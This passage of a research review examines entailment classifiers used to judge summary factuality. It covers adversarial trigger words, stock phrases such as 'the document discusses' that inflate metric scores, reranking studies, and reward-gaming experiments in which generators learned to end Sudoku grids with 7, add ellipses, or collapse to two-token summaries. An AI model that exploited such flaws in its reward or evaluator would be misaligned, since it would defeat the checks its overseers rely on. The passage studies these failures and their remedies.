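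*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out that adding a trigger to an NLI hypothesis can change its meaning, so some of the changed answers may be correct. A reader might take "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" as a denial, but it is harder to see how adding "tv" could make almost any true caption false.

### Leaving the entailment label and reaching it

Triggers were much less effective on contradictions. The five best triggers lowered ESIM's accuracy on these pairs by an average of 8 points, compared with 89 points for entailed pairs. The other two classifiers lost 18 and 19 points. The table shows the percentage of the time the Decomposable Attention Model chose each label, with and without some of the triggers.

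| Correct label | Trigger | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.1 | 98.4 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | none | 11.7 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.0 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.1 | 10.1 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 0.0 | 29.0 | 70.9 |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 2.9 | 31.3 | 65.8 |

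(For neutral pairs, the original table has the entailment and neutral figures in each other's columns. The order here matches the accuracies that Wallace and colleagues report elsewhere.)

Every trigger in the table lowered the share of pairs labelled entailment. When the label of a contradiction pair changed, it changed to neutral. Wallace and colleagues report that triggers mostly failed to turn neutral pairs into entailments.

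Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap is the cause. If the classifiers are more likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, a fixed trigger cannot exploit this, because no single word appears in every premise. They did not test this explanation, and there are at least two others.

One reason is that an extra word can easily add a claim that the premise does not support but rarely makes a false sentence true, so even a perfect classifier would be easier to move away from entailment than towards it. The other reason is that SNLI has no word that signals entailment as strongly as "nobody" signals contradiction. The search results fit this. Only five of the ten entailment triggers rank in the top 5% for that label, and some, such as "conspicuous", rank far lower. Eight of the ten neutral triggers and all ten contradiction triggers rank in the top 5%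 for their labels.

The more recent *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) only partly confirms the asymmetry. It deals mainly with film reviews but also applies the search to SNLI. The best trigger it reports for turning contradictions into entailments, "amusing", lowered accuracy on contradictions from 79.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on entailed pairs again fell much further, from 91.0% to 0.1%.

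Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for a trigger that would turn neutral pairs into entailments and found "mars", which cut accuracy on those pairs from 88.1% to 1.4%. They report only how often the classifier still chose the original label, not which label replaced it. The neutral pairs probably became contradictions rather than entailments, because the same search also returned "mars" as its trigger for turning entailments into contradictions. Their study builds on Wallace and colleagues' code, so it is closer to a replication than to a test of newer classifiers.

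They also tried "because" as a hand-picked trigger to move neutral pairs towards entailment, but it had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on neutral pairs to 95.7%. This fits SNLI, where annotators tended to add reasons when writing neutral hypotheses.

### Fixed phrases that raise a score

A small rise in the score can earn a generator more reward even if the label stays the same, and such rises may not show up in accuracy figures. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested scores directly in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (This is Byron Wallace, not the Eric Wallace of the trigger study.) They looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses".

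The phrase contains no facts and isn't a complete sentence, yet on its own it scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four automatic measures: SummaC-Conv, which is based on NLI, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained to score texts. Adding fixed phrases like this to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error did.

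This qualifies the asymmetry, since a fixed string chosen without any knowledge of the source can raise a support score. This is probably because the phrase is true of almost any document, while a stray word like "amusing" only damages the sentence it joins. Some measures, such as AlignScore, also score a text in pieces and combine the results, so an easy extra piece can make up for a bad one. That would be a fault in how the measure combines its scores, and it could occur without an artefact in the training data.

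Asking GPT-4o-mini directly to rate the summary was the only measure that resisted these phrases. But when Ramprasad and Wallace altered the source so that it contradicted well-known facts, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

### What a generator can supply

Unlike a fixed trigger, a generator reads each source before it writes, so it can reuse different words from each one. If a classifier gives higher scores to texts that share more words with the source, reinforcement learning on those scores would make such reuse more common. This is an inference from how the classifiers behave, since none of these experiments trained a generator.

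Ramprasad and Wallace provide evidence for the part of this inference about scoring. They took summaries that contained errors and added random sentences from the source without correcting the errors. This raised the summaries' scores on most of the measures, in many cases by as much as correcting the error did. A generator trained on such a measure could therefore get the same reward for copying a source sentence as for correcting an error.

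The errors on HANS suggest that a generator trained to exploit the lexical overlap heuristic might more often copy a clause without the "said that", "unless" or "probably" that limits it. A perfect classifier would penalise those omissions. It would still reward copying in general, so extra copying alone would not prove that the generator had inherited an artefact.

A generator can raise its score less by avoiding words that mark contradiction or a neutral pair than by increasing word overlap. Once it has stopped writing a word such as "never", it can gain nothing more from avoiding that word, whereas overlap can keep rising until the whole summary is copied. Some measures still reward avoiding negation. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries reworded with negations, even when the meaning stayed the same.

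## Choosing among candidate summaries by entailment score

Reranking leaves the generator unchanged, so any change in the error rate comes from the choice of candidate. Falke and colleagues tested reranking with five classifiers trained on SNLI or MNLI and asked crowd workers to check the chosen summaries.

The news articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. Workers read each summary next to its article, and a summary counted as incorrect if even one of its sentences was. On 100 articles, two summarisers that rephrased freely made errors in 25% and 26% of their summaries, while one that copied more made errors in 8%. Its errors included turning a sentence about a duchess's pregnancy into the claim that Prince George was "due to give birth to her second child".

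### How the score treats a summary

Suppose an article $D$ consists of sentences $d$, and a summary $S$ has the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$. If $N(d, s_j)$ is the classifier's probability that $d$ entails $s_j$, the summary's score is the average of its sentences' best matches in the article:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula and gives an example with three summary sentences, whose best matches score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, but it would be 0.985 without the third sentence.

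The third sentence in that example is unsupported, so deleting it should raise the score. But deleting any sentence that scores below the average also raises the score, even if the sentence is true and important. This effect comes from the formula, so it would occur even with an unbiased classifier that was less sure of some sentences than of others.

Averaging also departs from the human raters' rule, which was to count a summary as incorrect if any sentence was false. A summary with sentence scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 would beat one with three scores of 0.75. Taking the maximum is another weakness, because each additional article sentence is another chance for a wrong match. If each of 33 irrelevant sentences had an independent 2% chance of a high score, an invented claim would match at least one of them almost half the time.

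Scoring sentence by sentence is still better than comparing whole summaries with whole articles. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so that guessing scores 50%. An MNLI classifier reached 70.3% when it compared sentences and 56.4% when it compared whole texts.

### Choosing from five candidates

Falke and colleagues took their candidates from beam search, which builds several versions of a text in parallel and ranks them by the generator's probabilities. For each of 200 articles, they sampled five summaries from a beam of 100 and had workers label all five. For 107 articles, the five included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so the choice among them determined whether the selected summary was correct.

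For these 107 articles, the table shows how often an incorrect summary ranked first, how many articles went from an incorrect summary to a correct one, and how many went from correct to incorrect. InferSent and SSE are older classifiers that turn each of the two sentences into a list of numbers before comparing them.

| Ranked by | Incorrect summary first | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
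| Generator's own order | 42.1% | – | – |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| Decomposable Attention Model | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |

Choosing at random would have put an incorrect summary first 50.7% of the time, so the Decomposable Attention Model was no better than chance and worse than keeping the original order. BERT removed a third of the errors, although every article had a correct summary among its candidates.

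If a classifier's choices had no effect on correctness, each changed article would be as likely to improve as to worsen. A split at least as uneven as BERT's 25 to 10 would then occur about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that BERT helped, even after allowing for the five classifiers tested. The other four classifiers' splits are compatible with no effect.

### Choosing from a hundred

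For the final test, Falke and colleagues reranked all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 new articles. They used ESIM because they did not yet have the fine-tuned BERT model. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

Later papers often cite this result as a warning. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, write that the "best-ranking model" increased unfaithful summaries by 3%. But ESIM had come third when choosing from five candidates, and the increase is a net change of three articles, with 11 improved and 14 worsened. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 69% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of unfaithful summaries runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 13.

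The test therefore shows that ESIM brought no large benefit, but not that it did harm. It is even weaker evidence that choosing from more candidates makes the results worse, because the two tests used different articles and only the first guaranteed that a correct candidate was available. To isolate the effect of the number of candidates, Falke and colleagues would have had to rerank summaries of the same articles with five candidates and then with a hundred.

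There is a good theoretical reason to expect such an effect from some classifiers, though. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability $P_N$ that the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is correct. With the scores divided into bands from low to high, it is

$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^{N} - R_{b-1}^{N}\right)\pi_b$$

Here $R_b$ is the probability that a candidate scores in band $b$ or lower, and $\pi_b$ is the share of candidates in that band that are correct. The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of the $N$ scores falls in band $b$. As $N$ grows, the best score almost always falls in the top band, so the classifier's accuracy in lower bands has almost no effect on whether the chosen summary is correct.

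Suppose 40% of candidate summaries get low entailment scores, and half of those are correct. Another 50% get middling scores, and 90% of those are correct. The remaining 10% get top scores, but only half of those are correct. A summary picked at random would be wrong 30% of the time. The highest-scoring summary would be wrong 23% of the time with three candidates, 27% with five and 50% with a hundred. Choosing by score can therefore be better than choosing at random when there are few candidates, but worse when there are many.

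These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured whether ESIM's highest scores are this unreliable. Iyengar's formula also assumes that the candidates are independent, but beam search tends to produce many near-copies. A hundred beam-search candidates may therefore offer little more choice than a much smaller independent sample.

A stronger classifier gave a better result on a larger sample. Maynez and colleagues used a BERT classifier trained on MNLI to choose among four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Human raters found 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from that system's 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores.

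### The house built for inspection

One of Falke and colleagues' examples shows how a false sentence can reach the top of the score range. An article reported that the house built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate summary had the true sentence "the home was built for former prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie". Another had the false sentence "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The table gives each classifier's probability of entailment.

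| Sentence | InferSent | Decomposable Attention Model | SSE | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 34% | 86% | 54% | 94% | 99% |
| False | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

Every classifier gave the false sentence an entailment score of at least 96%, and only BERT scored the true sentence higher. Falke and colleagues suggest that news articles may differ too much from the photo captions in SNLI and the mixed genres in MNLI, on which the classifiers were trained. They also suggest that the classifiers may have relied on the lexical overlap heuristic, since the false sentence contains only words from the article.

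Word overlap with the article can explain why the false sentence scores so high, but not why InferSent gave the true sentence only 34%, because that sentence also consists entirely of the article's words. Overlap therefore does not explain why the false sentence scored higher in this example. Falke and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Laban and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the effects of the model and the training data. With the same scoring formula, the Decomposable Attention Model trained on SNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 56.9%. A pretrained model about the size of BERT reached 66.6% when trained on SNLI and 69.5% when trained on MNLI. Changing the model made a bigger difference than moving from SNLI's captions to MNLI's more varied text. But pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writing, so part of the gain from the better model may come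 from a smaller domain shift.

The false sentence is easier to catch from its grammar. In the article, "inspection" is linked to "opened", but in the summary it is linked to "built". *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) tests a simple rule that counts how many of a summary sentence's grammatical links also occur in the source. On a set of sentence pairs like this one, the rule picked the true sentence 74.8% of the time, slightly more often than a BERT classifier trained on MNLI (72.3%).

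### Benchmark accuracy and sentence pairs

Those pairs come from Falke and colleagues, who built them to test the classifiers without the complications of whole summaries. Each of the 373 items has one source sentence and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A classifier fails an item if it scores the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one. Crowd workers chose the incorrect sentence 16.1% of the time.

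| Classifier | Trained on | Accuracy on NLI benchmark | Failures on the 373 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| Decomposable Attention Model | SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| BERT | MNLI | 83.6% | 35.9% |
| SSE | MNLI | 73.7% | 37.3% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 70.3% | 41.3% |

(The benchmark is the one that matches each classifier's training data, so accuracies on SNLI and MNLI are not comparable.)

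Falke and colleagues concluded that accuracy on NLI benchmarks does not carry over directly to choosing summaries. Their figures only partly support this. Among classifiers trained on the same dataset, those with higher benchmark accuracy always failed on fewer pairs. In the test with five candidates, InferSent beat SSE despite its lower benchmark accuracy, but by only eight articles.

Goyal and Durrett provide better evidence of a mismatch. They trained ELECTRA, a pretrained model, on MNLI and tested checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on MNLI rose steadily, but accuracy on the 373 pairs varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who followed the usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the highest MNLI accuracy would have discarded the one that did best on the pairs.

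Goyal and Durrett take this as a sign that general entailment is a fundamentally different problem from detecting factual errors. Yet the MNLI checkpoint that did best on the pairs beat the best version of the specialised model they had built for the task. Training on MNLI can evidently produce a good selector, but good selectors cannot be identified by their MNLI accuracy.

A simpler explanation is that the two tests count errors differently. Benchmark accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while reranking depends on which candidate gets the higher entailment score. BERT would label both sentences about Fraser's house as entailed whether it gave them 99% and 96% or 96% and 99%, but reranking would choose a different sentence in each case. Candidate summaries of one article tend to reuse the same source words, so many of them will probably have scores this close,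 and a small change during training can reverse their order.

Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, found many such near-ties in a classifier trained on both MNLI and ANLI. In about two-thirds of the pairs it got wrong, the correct sentence's probability was more than 90% of the incorrect sentence's.

Unstable rankings may also explain why a repeat of Falke and colleagues' test gave a different result. Barrantes and Herudek's BERT, trained on MNLI, failed on 28.7% of the pairs, compared with 35.9% in the original test, and they could not explain the difference. Goyal and Durrett's BERT failed on 27.7%. These two results differ from the original by about as much as most of the classifiers in the table differ from one another, so the original ranking of the five is not very reliable.

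Newer models match people on this test. Goyal and Durrett's ELECTRA classifier failed on 18.0% of the pairs. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, asked ChatGPT which sentence in each pair was more consistent with the source. It failed on 14.8% of the pairs, fewer than the crowd workers did.

An entailment score judges each sentence alone, which is harder than comparing two side by side. In one example, a summary left out the words "half of" and so claimed that welfare recipients provided all of a company's income. ChatGPT accepted this summary when given it alone but rejected it when also given the correct version. Luo and colleagues suspect that similar wording caused the error.

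### Combining several measures

Developers can also rank candidates by more than one measure, so that a mistake in one has less influence. Wan and colleagues found that ranking by a single measure often lowered the scores on others. They therefore combined four measures, weighted to fit human judgements, and used the combined score to choose among ten candidates. Human raters found the chosen summaries more faithful than those from ordinary beam search.

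In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) also warn that a reranker can inherit the bias of a single measure. Their method adds a second score for how well a candidate agrees with 64 other summaries from the same generator. It raised most automatic measures of factuality, but human ratings of factuality on 50 articles changed little. On a five-point scale, the best version scored 4.87 and the generator's ordinary output 4.79, while two other versions scored slightly below 4.79. The raters saw no summaries chosen by a source-based measure alone, so their ratings cannot show whether the second score removed a bias.

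Combining measures helps only when their errors differ. Copying source sentences could raise scores on most of the measures that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, and it would also raise an average of those measures.

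## Generators trained on rewards with known flaws

Unlike reranking, reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of text common. This is hard to observe with an ordinary entailment classifier because nobody has a full list of its mistakes. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) therefore trained generators on rewards whose flaws they had planted or could trace in the data.

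Reward data can lead to bad text in three ways. Annotators may consistently mislabel one kind of example. The labels may be correct, but an irrelevant feature may happen to correlate with the good examples. Or the generator may write something unlike anything in the data, so training never determined how the reward should score it.

Pang and colleagues ran six experiments, three with Sudoku grids, two with machine translation and one with summarisation. Only the summarisation experiment, on a task called AgreeSum, has an entailment reward. The other five show what reinforcement learning can do with a flawed reward, so they are weaker evidence about summarisers trained on entailment scores. The generators first learned to imitate reference outputs and were then trained on the reward with a KL penalty. Pang and colleagues generally chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which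 makes gaming easier to see. They set out to show that gaming can happen rather than how often it does.

### Wrong labels on one kind of grid

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and no row, column or three-by-three box may repeat a number. Pang and colleagues wrote each grid out as a sequence, gave the generator the first 36 to 80 numbers and had it write the rest. A program can check whether each completed grid follows the rules, so the true success rate is known.

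The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. The classifier's data contained 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the data) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7.

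During training, the average reward rose above 0.8 and the share of grids ending in 7 settled at around 85%, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, solved 74.7%.

The test accuracy did not reveal this, partly because the 50,000 test grids came from the same flawed data. About 25 of them would have been invalid grids that ended in 7 but were labelled valid, so accepting them counted as correct. Even with the right labels, 25 mistakes would have lowered the accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

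The generator then changed how often the mistake came up. If $q$ is the share of grids that end in 7, and $a_7$ and $a_{\text{other}}$ are the classifier's true accuracies on grids that do and don't, its overall accuracy is

$$a = q\,a_7 + (1-q)\,a_{\text{other}}$$

On invalid grids ending in 7, $a_7$ is zero. With $q$ at 0.0005, as in the data, overall accuracy is about 99%. With $q$ at 0.85, the same classifier would have an overall accuracy of about 15%, if all those grids were invalid and its accuracy on other grids stayed the same.

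The reward itself pushed $q$ up. A generator that imitates the data ends about one grid in a thousand with a 7. Such a grid earns a high reward whether or not it is valid, while other grids must usually be valid to earn as much. Each update therefore makes a final 7 more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. Writing one number is also far easier than solving the puzzle. Once most grids end in 7, valid and invalid ones earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour the valid ones.

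Reranking would have been much safer here. If one candidate grid in a thousand ends in 7, a set of five candidates contains such a grid about 0.5% of the time, and a set of a hundred about 10% of the time.

Larger and newer models fail in the same way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly just slowed learning, even at rates of 20% or 50%. Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word did lasting damage, and how much depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that final accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python".

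The difference came from what the models learned to write along with the word. An answer can open with "Certainly" and still work through the sum, but with "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that whether a generator can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

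A small number of skewed labels can also bias a large reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs of responses to a reward model's training data in which the preferred response used a list and the other did not. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Generators trained on rewards biased towards lists and bold text used more of both. The effect was strongest when the reward model kept scoring new outputs during training, which fits the feedback loop in the Sudoku experiment.

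### Correct labels with a give-away feature

A reward can be flawed even when every training label is correct. In their next Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones, all correctly labelled. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last row contained a repeated number. A classifier could therefore do very well by checking only that row, and theirs reached 99.9% accuracy.

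The generator learned to avoid repeats in the last row, but 92.8% of the grids with no repeat there were still invalid. The average rewards over the first 1,500 training steps explain why.

| Grid written by the generator | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat in the last row (always invalid) | 13,053 | 0.670 |
| No repeat, but invalid | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| No repeat, and valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |

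Removing the repeat gained about 0.31 in reward. Solving the rest of the puzzle, which is much harder, gained another 0.016.

The translation experiment used real annotations, in which experts had marked the errors in machine translations from Chinese to English. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to score each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) by whether it lay outside any marked error. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses unmarked. When the classifier's scores served as the reward, the share of sampled translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training.

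In another run, the favoured token was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the data and had no marked error in about 95% of its occurrences. The generator produced sentences such as "the newspaper in ankara has been able to conduct the military information". In a third run, "in accordance with" became common. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such phrase would only lead the generator to another, perhaps less noticeable one.

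The 98.3% probably overstates how unusual ellipses are, since most tokens in a decent translation are free of errors. Pang and colleagues also define a translation's total reward as the sum of its token rewards, so an extra token that scores close to 1 raises the total even if it adds nothing to the translation. Some of the ellipses may therefore come from summing the rewards, much as a stock phrase at the end of a summary raised scores on the measures that Ramprasad and Wallace tested.

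### Outputs the reward data never covered

In the last Sudoku experiment, every grid in the reward data ended in 1. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on its test set and wrongly accepted one of 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 1. It accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. The trained generator earned an average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

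A translation experiment showed a milder form of the problem. The reward was BLEURT, a measure trained on human ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. On long source texts, BLEURT gave highly repetitive output an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for normal output, so the reward did not discourage repetition. The output grew more repetitive while the average score on the full test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, so a developer looking only at BLEURT would have missed the problem.

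### AgreeSum and the two-token summaries

*AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of summarising what several news articles about one event have in common, with every article supporting the whole summary. For each of 7,750 article-summary pairs, five annotators judged whether the article contained all the information in the summary, and the majority answer became the label. A classifier trained on MNLI did badly on these pairs and labelled most of them not entailed, so the team trained classifiers on the new labels.

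The reward in the 2022 study was a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same labels, with an accuracy of 79%. The generator was BART, a pretrained model that can write summaries. After training, more than 90% of its summaries had two tokens or fewer, whereas the shortest summary in the reward data had seven.

This experiment is the closest of the six to NLI, since the classifier judges whether one text supports another. But its labels came from AgreeSum, so the word patterns that annotators left in SNLI and MNLI cannot explain the collapse. The classifier's 79% accuracy does not explain it either, because random mistakes across the summaries would mostly have slowed training, as in the arithmetic experiments, and the Sudoku classifiers failed despite far higher accuracy.

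*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in work on reasoning. When a model was trained on the verdicts of a large language model, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of empty openings such as "Thought process:".

The original *AgreeSum* paper had also trained a summariser on an entailment reward, with better results. The reward added 1 for each of four articles that the classifier judged to entail the summary and subtracted 1 for each that it did not. A summary that all four support scores 4, and adding a detail found in only two of them lowers the score to 0. Without a second objective to keep the language natural, training on this reward also led to heavily degenerate output. When the summariser was trained with both, human raters judged 66.0% of article–summary pairs entailed, compared with 54.0% for the best summariser that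 wrote its own sentences and had no entailment reward.

An entailment reward can therefore improve summaries by human standards. The new summariser copied less than the comparison system, with 47% of its three-word sequences appearing in the articles compared with 60%, so heavier copying does not explain the gain. Its summaries were also more general, which is what a reader would want from a task that asks for common ground. For example, the comparison system named three late-night television hosts who were recording without an audience, while the new one wrote that late-night talk shows in New York City were doing so.

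The team then tried reranking in addition to training, keeping whichever of eight candidates a larger classifier scored highest. The table gives the percentage of article–summary pairs judged entailed.

| Summariser | Classifier, before and after reranking | Human raters, before and after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate, one article at a time | 56.8 → 60.8 | 54.0 → 56.8 |
| Trained to imitate, several articles at once | 50.8 → 53.2 | 49.0 → 58.3 |
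| Both kinds of imitation training | 49.7 → 53.7 | 50.7 → 59.3 |
| Trained with the entailment reward | 62.8 → 68.2 | 66.0 → 63.3 |

The classifier's figures had to rise, because the same classifier chose the summaries. The human figures rose for the three summarisers that had never trained on an entailment reward and fell slightly for the one that had. With 600 pairs per system, a fall of 2.7 points is too small to be evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a gain. Perhaps training had already achieved most of the improvement possible with the classifiers' scores, so the candidates that still scored highest did so more because of errors the classifiers shared. The trained summariser also started higher, so it had less room to improve.

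### How a text can be entailed and useless

The annotators' question explains much of the collapse. They had to say whether the article contained all the information in the summary. A hypothetical summary consisting only of the word "Brazil" contains no claim that the article could fail to support, so the answer is arguably yes.

The same logic favours short summaries in general. If a summary makes $m$ claims and the article supports each independently with probability $p$, it supports all of them with probability $p^m$. With $p$ at 0.95, this is 77% for five claims, 95% for one and 100% for none. Rashkin and colleagues first ask whether a text can be understood on its own, which would have ruled out most two-token fragments.

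But the classifier may also have been wrong about them. It had never seen a summary of fewer than seven tokens, and classifiers can be confident about fragments that people find meaningless. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with a classifier trained on SNLI. They repeatedly deleted from each hypothesis the word that mattered least to the classifier's answer, stopping before its label changed. The shortened hypotheses averaged 1.5 words. When the correct label was entailment, people chose it 76.4% of the time with the full hypothesis and 27.7% with the shortened one, which is less than guessing would give.

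These people evidently did not treat most fragments as entailed, which counts against explaining the collapse by logic alone. But they had three labels to choose from and were not told to check whether all the information was supported. The classifier also gave each fragment the same label as the original sentence. For example, it still labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction when the sentence was reduced to "dancing", even though the premise described people dancing. Shortness alone therefore does not make an SNLI classifier predict entailment.

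The AgreeSum results fit both explanations, because both predict near-empty summaries. A third possible explanation is that shorter summaries in the AgreeSum data were more often labelled entailed, and the classifier extended that trend to lengths it had never seen. Annotators could test this directly by labelling a sample of the two-token summaries. If they accepted the summaries, the fault would lie mainly in the question, and if they rejected them, mainly in the classifier.

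### Which routes lead through NLI data

The table sets the three routes beside their nearest counterparts in NLI.

| Route | Known flaw | NLI counterpart | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic label errors | Invalid grids ending in 7, labelled valid | Unsupported hypotheses of one kind, labelled entailed | Analogy |
| Give-away feature with correct labels | No repeat in the last row; ellipses | Absence of "never" or "because"; words shared with the premise | Analogy for generators, though classifiers do learn such cues |
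| Outputs outside the data | Summaries under seven tokens | Texts unlike the hypotheses in SNLI, MNLI or ANLI | Direct for an entailment reward, analogy for these datasets |

Systematic label errors are the flaw least like annotation artefacts, because most of the SNLI and MNLI pairs that carry the artefacts are labelled correctly. ANLI may be more prone to such errors, because nobody checked the labels that matched the model's predictions. Any wrong labels among them would tend to reflect the model's biases, but this is a conjecture.

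The give-away feature resembles annotation artefacts much more closely. A repeat in the last row signals an invalid grid, just as "nobody" signals a contradiction in SNLI, and the generator earned most of its extra reward by avoiding such repeats. Both kinds of cue are also partly sound, because a valid grid has no repeats and shared words often accompany entailment. However, the Sudoku cue was far stronger than most cues in MNLI, and the experiment does not show how weak a cue must be before a generator stops exploiting it.

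Some evidence about outputs outside the data comes from an actual NLI dataset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained summarisers with rewards from classifiers fine-tuned on ANLI, and the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This could again reflect correct entailment scoring rather than classifier error, because a summary without a number has one less claim to get wrong.

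### Remedies and their limits

Pang and colleagues discuss two kinds of remedy: keeping the generator close to ordinary text, and repairing the reward.

The KL penalty belongs to the first kind, and it was in use when these failures occurred. Ellipses spread despite a penalty coefficient of 0.1, and repetition remained a problem in the BLEURT experiment even with strong penalties. A stronger penalty can help, but a developer needs a measure other than the flawed reward to choose its strength. The penalty also ties the generator to its starting model, which may have learned from too few reference summaries or may tend to write text that is too short or repetitive.

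Another way to keep the text ordinary is to train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell generated summaries from human-written ones, and to penalise the generator when the discriminator succeeds. This was the extra objective in the original *AgreeSum* study, where adding it turned degenerate output into summaries that raters preferred. A two-token summary is easy to tell from a real one, and Pang and colleagues expect a discriminator to catch such obvious failures. But these systems are hard to train, and a fluent sentence that drops an important "unless" would look human-written.

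Repairing the reward means correcting its mistakes on the texts the generator has learned to write. Pang and colleagues consider repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive, and each round can pass the annotators' biases on to the reward. Cheaper corrections can work when the failure is already known. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model answers down to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the openings that contained no answer. Feng and colleagues trained their SNLI classifier to be uncertain about shortened hypotheses. Its accuracy did not change, but the average length of the fragments rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

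Deleting the suspect data is less attractive because it can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair of responses with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Training the reward model to separate formatting from quality removed most of the bias without this loss. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects the reward model during scoring, and its sample responses show little of the extra length and bold text that the uncorrected model encouraged.

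Averaging several reward models may not help either. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five separately pretrained classifiers, but all five gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers, and so did their average.

None of these repairs would fix the problem in AgreeSum unless the annotators were also asked a different question. Annotators asked whether the article contains all the information in a two-token summary could still answer yes, and the new labels would train the classifier to reward the kind of summary the developers wanted to prevent.

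## Training a summariser on an entailment reward

Roit and colleagues trained a summariser on the scores of an NLI classifier, so an annotation artefact could have passed from an NLI dataset, through the classifier, into the summaries. They state that the classifier's biases did pass into the summaries. They also tracked how individual summaries changed during training, which allows a partial check of that claim. Many of the changes match what an artefact would produce, but most of these would also be expected from ordinary logic.

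### The reward and the training loop

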